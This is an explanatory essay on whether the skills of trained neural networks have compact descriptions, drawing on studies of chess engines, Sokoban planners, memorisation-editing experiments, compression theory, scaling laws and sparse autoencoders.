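AlphaZero gets this knowledge from a neural network with two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the *value* predicts the result of the game. The program combines them in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of positions as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, each time choosing the move a with the highest

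Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average predicted result after move a, P(a) is the move's probability under the policy, N is the number of earlier visits to the position, N(a) is the number of those visits that continued with move a, and c is a constant.

2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It includes the predicted result in the averages for all the moves that led there, reversing the sign at each turn.
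4. After a set number of repetitions, it plays the move it has visited most often.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.01. Since Q is always between −1 and 1, the search may never examine a brilliant move if the policy gives it a very low probability.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, learns both outputs. The engine plays against itself, and training adjusts the policy to match the share of search visits each move received and the value to match the game's final result. Search thus improves the guidance for later searches.

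The tree search and the rules of chess each take about a page of code. The AlphaZero network that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* has 27.6 million weights, or about 55 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, does not receive the rules and also learns to predict the consequences of moves, so weights replace the page of code for the rules.

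Ruoss and colleagues also measured playing strength with and without search. The table gives Elo ratings from their tournament. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent.

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Adding search to the value network gains 440 to 480 points. The value network can only choose a move by scoring the position after each legal move, which is already a search one move deep.

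### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that search is a way of compressing complicated behaviour. A list of every turn on the way out of a long maze is long, whereas a general path-finding method is short and also works in other mazes. If the maze has 2,000 junctions with two exits each, for example, the list takes up to 2,000 bits, and a 200-character path-finding program takes 1,600.

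They also give a toy model of when it pays for a learned system to search. Training can make P choices, each of which halves the set of candidate behaviours. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that makes x further halvings in each new situation, and divide the rest among N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and a search with x = 20 uses 2,000 of it. With ten situations, each gets 1,000 halvings without the search and 820 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 without it and 28 with it. The search gives each situation more halvings when there are more than 100 situations.

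The model assumes that every situation requires completely different behaviour, which is much of what is in dispute. If 1,000 situations fell into ten families whose members could share heuristics, stored heuristics would again be the better choice. Hubinger and colleagues add that a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance, just as a time limit in chess favours looking moves up in endgame tables over working them out from the rules.

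John Wentworth (johnswentworth 2022) extended the idea in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. His *general-purpose search* takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan. He pictures it building the plan piece by piece rather than listing whole plans and scoring them. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be, and leaves the exact route for later. Similarly, the search can split a route from Los Angeles to Seattle at places such as Sacramento and use the same procedure to find each part.

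A planner that accepts any goal can take much less space than a table of what to do for each goal. Suppose 1,000 towns have about three roads each. A table that gives the next road for every start and destination has 999,000 entries and takes about 1.6 million bits. A map of the 1,500 roads takes 45,000 bits, at 30 bits for each road's two ends and its length, and a path-finding program adds one or two thousand bits. But the map is still a list of separate facts, and no path-finding program makes it shorter.

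### Guidance has to come from somewhere

Wentworth accepts that no efficient search could solve every problem that is short to state. Many such problems are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for one of them would give fast methods for thousands of others for which none is known. A usable search therefore relies on heuristics suited to its environment, and there might be a long tail of them.

His first answer is that a short procedure can generate some heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. If a maze had no walls, for example, the shortest path would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to which way to go in the real maze. His second answer is that heuristics tend to depend on the environment rather than the goal. A person with little free time should look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a holiday or a dental appointment.

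These answers reduce how much a planner has to store for each new goal. The total may still be large, because the planner also needs everyday facts, such as that frozen food melts and that shops close on public holidays. Choosing which actions to consider takes knowledge too. While the rules of chess determine every legal move, there is no such list of what a person could do in a kitchen.

### Strong chess without a search program

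A large enough network can replace much of the search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. They trained transformers to predict these estimates, then had them play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

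The largest model, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Almost 99 percent of the puzzle positions were new to it, so memorised positions cannot explain the result. But it had trouble finishing won games because it could switch between ways of winning from move to move, so the researchers let Stockfish choose when its top five moves all looked certain to win.

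In the tournament, the transformer was rated 2299, and AlphaZero with search was rated 2470 with a network a tenth of the size. They used roughly similar computation per move, since the transformer runs about 30 times, once per legal move, and AlphaZero's smaller network runs 400 times. The result favours the compression argument, although the two systems were trained differently and AlphaZero also sees the earlier moves of the game. Play without search also requires less than the transformer's 540 megabytes, since Leela's policy network is about as strong with 109 million parameters.

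### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's policy network, a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, then looked inside Leela's network for signs of the third move, the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

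First, they replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the third move's destination was enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, no other square had as much as a third of that effect on the log odds. Second, they found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, was enough to lower a 50 percent probability of the right first move to 18 percent or less. Third, a simple classifier could read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network.

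Jenner and colleagues had selected positions that call for look-ahead and followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move and evidence that Leela considers alternative lines. The network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways, as a general procedure would. But in positions where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, one attention head matters more than any other, and that head has less effect in other kinds of position. In some kinds, no single head has much effect. Leela may therefore have several specialised forms of look-ahead. Nobody has yet described its method precisely enough to write it as a short program.

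Leela can also find long plans that are hard to see by calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples from a newer network with 240 million parameters, including a famous manoeuvre in which the grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king across the board. The example does not show whether the network searched for this plan internally or recognised the type of position.

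### Preferences that override a plan

Leela may play the wrong move even when its look-ahead finds the right one. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. Most of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and in 68 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

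The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. In 97 percent of cases, the network's value output was already higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after its chosen move. Searching just one move ahead could therefore have corrected nearly all these mistakes.

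This resembles *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. They suggest that people's values, and perhaps those of trained networks, consist of many *shards*. Each shard influences decisions in situations like those in which it led to rewards. A small child who has enjoyed juice might at first reach for it only when it is in sight, and later learn to plan a trip to the kitchen. If Pope and Turner are right, the goal that guides a search could be a long list of preferences tied to particular circumstances rather than a single short instruction, even if the search itself is short.

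The best-known test involved a much simpler network, which Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network to other squares by changing them. The network's goals depended on context, as shard theory predicts, but it had only two goals rather than a long list, and the researchers' ability to redirect it is closer to Wentworth's picture.

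### Plans for pushing boxes

The clearest example so far of a learned planning method comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, and no known method solves all large levels quickly.

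Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no explicit model of the rules, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They could read from the network's activity whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built the routes from both ends at once and sometimes abandoned one that was blocked.

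To check that the routes affected its behaviour, they designed levels with a short solution and a longer one, then altered the network's activity to favour the longer one. In the last layer, this worked 98.8 percent of the time for the player's own path and 80.6 percent for a box's path, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random changes of similar size. Extra time also improves the plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network sometimes paces before acting, which keeps it from making a greedy push before its plan has settled.

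*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the method in the weights of a similar network. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network's convolutions extend routes one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls put negative values into these channels, and the same weights pass those values back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route form. Erasing the contents of the 59 route channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent.

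A person could write this method as a short program. The network's version is longer, with 20 separate channels for box movements in only four directions. It is also more general than its training required. The network had seen only 10 × 10 grids, but it solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

Critics question whether "search" is a useful name for what networks do. *Searching for Search* argues that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest, and *Searching for Searching for Search* doubts that looking for them is worthwhile. For description length, the name matters less than whether a short program can do the same job, and in Sokoban one apparently can. But Sokoban's rules are also short, so the game cannot show whether a short planner can work with a large body of knowledge.

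### Very small networks

Small networks have also done surprisingly well on puzzles that require little knowledge. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million parameters in two layers, which it applies repeatedly to revise a draft answer. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and rearranged copies of them, it solved 87 percent of a set of very hard ones. It scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to infer the rule that connects each pair.

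CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu also published in 2025, tries to solve each puzzle by searching for the shortest description of its grids, including an answer for the missing one. It has 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights for every puzzle. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with no training data beyond the puzzle being solved. Because it keeps no weights from one puzzle to the next, the whole solver is its code, although the designers built in helpful symmetries, such as treating all colours alike.

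In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on a different set of puzzles. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from stored knowledge and how much from better methods. Even a perfect Sudoku score would provide little evidence about the length of the solution, because a page of ordinary code can solve any Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking.

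### Reasoning with the facts removed

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed that language models could be reduced to a *cognitive core* that lacks most of their encyclopedic knowledge but can still reason and look things up. He suggested a few billion parameters, and later that one billion might be enough. At 16 bits per parameter, one billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes, so even this core would be far larger than a search procedure.

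Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, came close to testing whether reasoning and recall can be separated. They measured how sharply a language model's loss rises when its weights change in different directions, averaged over about 20 million tokens. Directions that many kinds of text rely on have a large average effect, while those that matter only for a few memorised passages have a small one. The researchers removed the small-effect directions from three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 and tested it again.

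| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Problems that rely on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. This is the expected result if the model stores rare facts separately and common ones in more widely used parts of its weights.

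Arithmetic does not fit a simple division between reasoning and recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Addition has a very short rule, yet the edit damaged it more than factual recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorised sums or uses narrow, specialised parts of its weights for calculation. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found would be examples of such parts. The method therefore measures how widely tasks share the model's weights, not whether a task has a short solution. Logical reasoning survived the edit, but this does not show that it is compact, since billions of weights remained.

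Supplying the source text restored nearly all of the lost performance on factual questions, which suggests that a model can read and reason without having stored the answers. *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories* (2025), from Apple, built the separation of reasoning from stored knowledge into training. For each input, a model with 160 million parameters fetched another 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion, and it did about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. The 160 million parameters used for every input were only about 3 percent of the total.

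Looking things up still requires knowing what to look up. Someone planning a dinner can check whether a dish contains nuts, but will do so only if it occurs to them that a guest might be allergic.

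## How one could show that a bag of heuristics is the shortest description

One line of code shows that modular addition has a compact algorithm. Nobody can show as directly that a task has no description much shorter than a long list of heuristics. A much shorter program would disprove that claim, but failing to find one only makes it more likely. For example, the first million binary digits of π pass the usual tests for randomness. A researcher who did not recognise them would probably find no shorter description, though a few lines of code can print them.

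### Chaitin's limit

A proof that no shorter description exists would be better than a failed search for one, but Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs for long descriptions. Suppose a set of axioms and a program that checks proofs together take 5,000 bits, and the axioms can prove, for some particular string, that no program shorter than 10,000 bits prints it. Another program could then go through all proofs, starting with the shortest, until it finds such a proof, and print the string. This program would consist of the axioms, the checker and a few extra lines, perhaps 5,500 bits. But it would print a string that supposedly needs 10,000, so the axioms would have proved something false. True axioms therefore cannot prove such a statement for any length much greater than their own.

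Most strings need long descriptions. A simple count of the available programs shows that fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but nobody can prove that it has none. Finzi and colleagues contrast Chaitin's limit of a few thousand bits with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

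Mathematicians can prove lower bounds for restricted kinds of solution. For example, two-layer networks need exponential width to combine long sequences of group elements. But such bounds do not apply to programs in general, which can take more steps.

### When the bag itself can be compressed

A long list of heuristics may itself have a short description. Suppose a network uses 1,000 heuristics of 60 bits each, or 60,000 bits in total. If they all fill in the blanks of one 500-bit template, and the values take 20 bits per heuristic, the total falls to 20,500 bits. If the values run through a range, a loop can generate them, and the whole bag takes little more than 500 bits. The template and the loop are then the compact algorithm. This was the case for the 25 coset tests in S5 networks and the 1,036 patterns for legal moves in Othello.

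One could check whether the heuristics share a template by giving a compression program 900 of them and measuring how many bits it needs to encode the other 100. If it needs fewer bits than it would without the 900, the heuristics have something in common. If it doesn't, they may be independent, or the program may have missed a pattern.

### Arguments from the success of learning

Several researchers have nevertheless concluded that the contents of a trained network, or of a brain, have no short description. The best known is the computer scientist Rich Sutton. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that search and learning, which exploit more and more computation, have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He infers that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build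 in only the methods for discovering them. He would leave out simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries.

The history supports Sutton's advice better than it supports the inference. The short theories people wrote down did worse than learned solutions, but that could happen even if a better short theory exists. In chess, the winning program of 1997 relied on massive search, which Sutton himself calls the simpler approach, and the approach full of chess knowledge lost. He also says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, which are symmetries that people built in.

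Lillicrap and Kording are more cautious. They point out that researchers already have a complete description of a trained network, in the sense that they can compute and inspect any part of it, but lack a compact one. They think a compact description may still be found, but also consider it possible that the brain is much harder than Go and has no compact description under any realistic assumption.

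In *Direct-fit to nature*, the neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) compare learning with evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding why a design works. A network with millions of adjustable connections and millions of observations can do the same. In their account, it uses local computations to interpolate between cases rather than learning simple rules that people could interpret. They suggest that the brain may also rely on such models, which are blind to the underlying rules and causes.

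This is a claim about the solution, and the target may still be short. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) found in simulations that direct fitting is a workable way to learn to see. It calls the resulting models complex but conceptually simple, because the fitting process is simple. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* mentions a similar proposal to describe a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, though a full description would again have to include the training data.

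An informal proposal from 2024, the *heuristics hypothesis*, goes further and holds that everything a network computes breaks down into simple local functions, some of which take the outputs of others as inputs. Critics replied that this predicts nothing, since any computation breaks down this way if the pieces are small enough. Anyone can understand a computer's individual logic gates, but a list of them explains very little about what the computer is doing. The hypothesis would make predictions if it limited the pieces, for example by allowing each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others or to pass on at most 30 bits. It could instead predict that the list of heuristics is about as short, measured in bits, as any description of the same behaviour. Several tests are relevant to that prediction.

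### Growth with the amount of text

One test is whether the length of the best model of a text levels off as the text gets longer. If it does, the source has a finite description that the learner has more or less found. This need not be a compact algorithm, because a lookup table with 5,000 entries also stops growing once it is complete. If the model keeps growing, there is always more to learn about the source.

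The German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed around 1990 that language keeps growing in this sense. Let H(t) be the average number of bits needed to encode the first t words of a text with the best possible probabilities, and let h be the number of bits per word that remain however much a reader has already read. *Hilberg's hypothesis* is that

H(t) − ht ∝ t^β,

with β between 0 and 1. The left side is the extra cost of not yet knowing what earlier text could have taught. For a source with a fixed number of hidden states, this extra cost has an upper limit. Under Hilberg's hypothesis it has none.

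Hilberg put β at 0.5, based on data for passages of at most 100 symbols. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) cites later estimates of about 0.8 from texts of up to billions of words, with little difference between languages or between alphabetic and other scripts. At 0.8, a text ten times as long contains about 6.3 times as much to learn. The later estimates come from a compression program, which may miss regularities that a better one would find.

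To explain where the growth could come from, Dębowski uses an artificial source called the *Santa Fe process*. It has an endless list of facts, each a single bit decided by a coin toss. At every step, the source picks a number k, with small numbers more likely according to a power law, and outputs k and the kth fact. The first time a fact comes up, its value takes one bit to encode. Later mentions take none, because the value never changes. The number of extra bits, H(t) − ht, therefore equals the average number of different facts mentioned so far.

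The number of different facts grows as a vocabulary does. The number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length (*Heaps' law*), which follows from Zipf's law under fairly broad conditions. If the kth fact has probability proportional to k^(−a), the number of different facts grows as t^(1/a), so β = 1/a. One can count the facts in a text from this process by counting its distinct numbers. Going from words to facts in real language requires further assumptions.

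The resulting scaling exponents are those of the quanta model, 1 − β for data and (1 − β)/β for parameters. With β = 0.8, these are 0.20 and 0.25, which are higher than the values Kaplan and colleagues measured and lower than those from the reanalysed Chinchilla results. Dębowski doubts that any derivation of this kind can account for so much variation in the measured exponents.

Continued growth would still not prove that the text has no short description. If the facts in the Santa Fe process were the binary digits of π instead of coin tosses, a learner's model would grow at the same rate unless the learner recognised the digits.

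A limit on time can also cause growth, as with the gliders of rule 54. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, produces similar patterns that move and collide. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth learning to grow without bound as the board gets larger, but they have not proved it.

### Coding a network by its training curve

The size of a network's weights is a poor measure of how much it has learned, since most networks can store far more than they do. *Prequential coding* sends data without sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using its network's current probabilities, and both then train on that piece. They repeat this for each further piece, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits is the sum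 of the losses during training, plus the length of a short program.

This total is a valid upper bound, and it is sometimes small. In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used the method to encode the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits, given the images. A plain list of the labels takes 199,000 bits, and their code took about 4,100, or 2 percent. For the labels of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, the code took about 27 percent as many bits as the plain list. Recognising digits is therefore a compact task by the measure used earlier for words in classes, at least for images like these, even though writing out the networks' weights would take millions of bits.

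To separate what the network has learned from what remains unpredictable, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the fully trained network would have needed for the same data. If Z_i is the ith piece, P_i the network just before training on it and P_M the final network, the estimated length of the final network is

sum over i of [ log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) ].

The area between the training loss curve and its final level is an estimate of epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn.

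For data that follow a scaling law, the estimate has a simple form when computation is plentiful:

S = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β).

Here D is the number of tokens, B and β are the constants of the data term in the scaling law (β is not Hilberg's exponent here), and S is in the same unit as the loss. With the original Chinchilla constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 100 billion bits of structure. That would fill about four million pages, but it is only about 4 percent of the bits that remain unpredictable in the text. The reanalysed constants give about 70 billion bits. A text ten times as long would contain 5.2 times as much structure with the original constants and 4.3 times as much with the reanalysed ones. Dębowski's formula also gives the power 1 − β for Hilberg's exponent, so the two approaches agree on how the growth relates to the loss curve.

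In their smaller experiments, Finzi and colleagues found the highest epiplexity in text, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values.

The subtraction is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds is not an upper bound. A stricter method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network, and the sender uses bits only to encode the difference between their predictions. This produces an actual code for the student. The code is usually several times shorter than the first estimate, but takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

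A low figure from the stricter method shows that a short description of the learned model exists, but a high figure is much weaker evidence that none does, because it also depends on how the network learns. In a sparse parity task, for example, a network might need a million examples before it finds the ten relevant bits. Until then, each example adds about one bit to the area under its loss curve, for a total of about a million bits, even though the rule can be written in 44 bits and a line of code.

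### Compression records and smaller networks

One can also hold an open competition instead of measuring one learner. Marcus Hutter founded the Hutter Prize in 2006 to reward better compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia, which has been one billion bytes long since 2020. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can hide knowledge of English in it. Between 2019 and September 2024, the record fell 5 percent, from 116.7 million bytes to 110.8 million.

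A long tail of small regularities should produce slow progress of this kind. Discovering a compact core of English might cause a sudden drop in the record, but even a great discovery about grammar could be hard to see. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that what an adult has learned about English comes to only 1.6 million bytes, or 1.4 percent of the record. Much of the rest of the file presumably consists of names, dates and choices of wording that no grammar could predict.

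The rules also limit the program to about two days on a single processor core, so a short program that ran for a year could not win. Fabrice Bellard's NNCP, which is not held to these limits, compresses the same sample to about 107 million bytes. It trains a transformer while compressing, much as in prequential coding.

*Distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, tests how much of the large network is superfluous. DistilBERT (Sanh et al., 2019) has 40 percent fewer parameters than the language model BERT and kept 97 percent of its performance on a set of language tests. To compare description lengths fairly, one would have to add a list of the answers that the small network gets wrong.

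Smaller models have also improved through better data and training. Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number of parameters needed for a given score on standard tests was halving about every three months. This is good evidence that earlier models were far from the shortest descriptions of whatever those tests measure. The same may not be true for the long tail, since standard tests contain few rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* infers a model's size from its factual recall, which would not work if the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen at the same pace.

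The clearest sign that a long list is necessary would be networks that stop shrinking at about the size their independent facts require. But attempts to shrink a network can also fail for other reasons. For example, small networks are often harder to train, even when a small solution exists.

### Proof length

Another approach measures how much work it takes to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers from 0 to 63. Four numbers have about 16.8 million possible combinations. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes a lot of computation.

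A shorter proof uses the mechanism. The network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof can check these two steps separately instead of every combination. It usually guarantees less, for example only that the accuracy is at least some figure below the true one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate accounts of it gave tighter guarantees. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of check on their networks for S5.

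A long proof of a network's performance may reflect an untidy network rather than a complicated task. If a network were a bag of unrelated heuristics, one would expect any good guarantee to require about as much work as checking the cases one by one. But Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a task whose rule is a single word of code, `max`. Their networks' weights contained small errors without any pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst way, even if they nearly cancel out in practice.

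The method also needs an exact statement of the right answer for every input. It is easy to write one for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for naming the object in a photograph, so a proof could only cover a particular collection of labelled pictures.

### Cases outside the training range

A rule such as `a+b` covers numbers of any size, whereas a table covers only the inputs listed in it. If a network trained on short inputs also handles much longer ones, it has probably learned a compact procedure. If it fails on the longer ones, that is weaker evidence that no compact procedure exists, because ordinary training can miss a short rule, as it does with some formal languages.

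The two kinds of solution can also occur together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked language models to decode words with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and to write out their steps. GPT-4 was generally better at small shifts than at large ones, as one would expect if it repeated a small step and sometimes made a mistake. But it was unusually good at a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the internet. Some of its skill therefore seems to come from a general procedure and some from familiarity with particular cases. Even the general procedure could be a set of heuristics applied repeatedly, such as one that turns *a* into *b* and another that turns *b* into *c*.

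The cipher has a one-line rule whichever method a model uses. For natural tasks, the equivalent test is often unclear. Made-up words such as *wug* work well for testing word endings, but nobody can recognise a ziggurat without having learned what one is. A useful test would separate cases that known rules should cover from cases that require new facts. If every learner, including people, did poorly even on the cases covered by known rules, it would be more plausible that a bag of heuristics is the shortest description.

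### Counting the parts of larger networks

The explanations of scaling also differ on what a larger network contains. If the quanta model is right, the number of parts needed to explain a network should keep growing with its size. In the manifold and superposition accounts, that number need not grow, because a larger network mainly does the same things more accurately.

Researchers try to find the parts with *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reproducing a larger language model's activity with the same accuracy takes a larger dictionary. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activity with the dictionary's version, its loss rose to that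 of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training computation, so even 16 million features left out a good deal.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) looked for features that represent particular concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name every borough. The rarer a concept was in the training data, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a feature for it. This fits the idea of a long tail of separate items.

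However, the number of features depends partly on the method. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one often splits a feature into several narrower ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath pointed out in 2025 that a dictionary can use a great many features to represent a single curved surface. For example, if a model represents numbers as points on a circle, a dictionary might have a separate feature for each short arc. A thousand such features would look like a thousand entries in a list, but the formula for the circle could replace them all.
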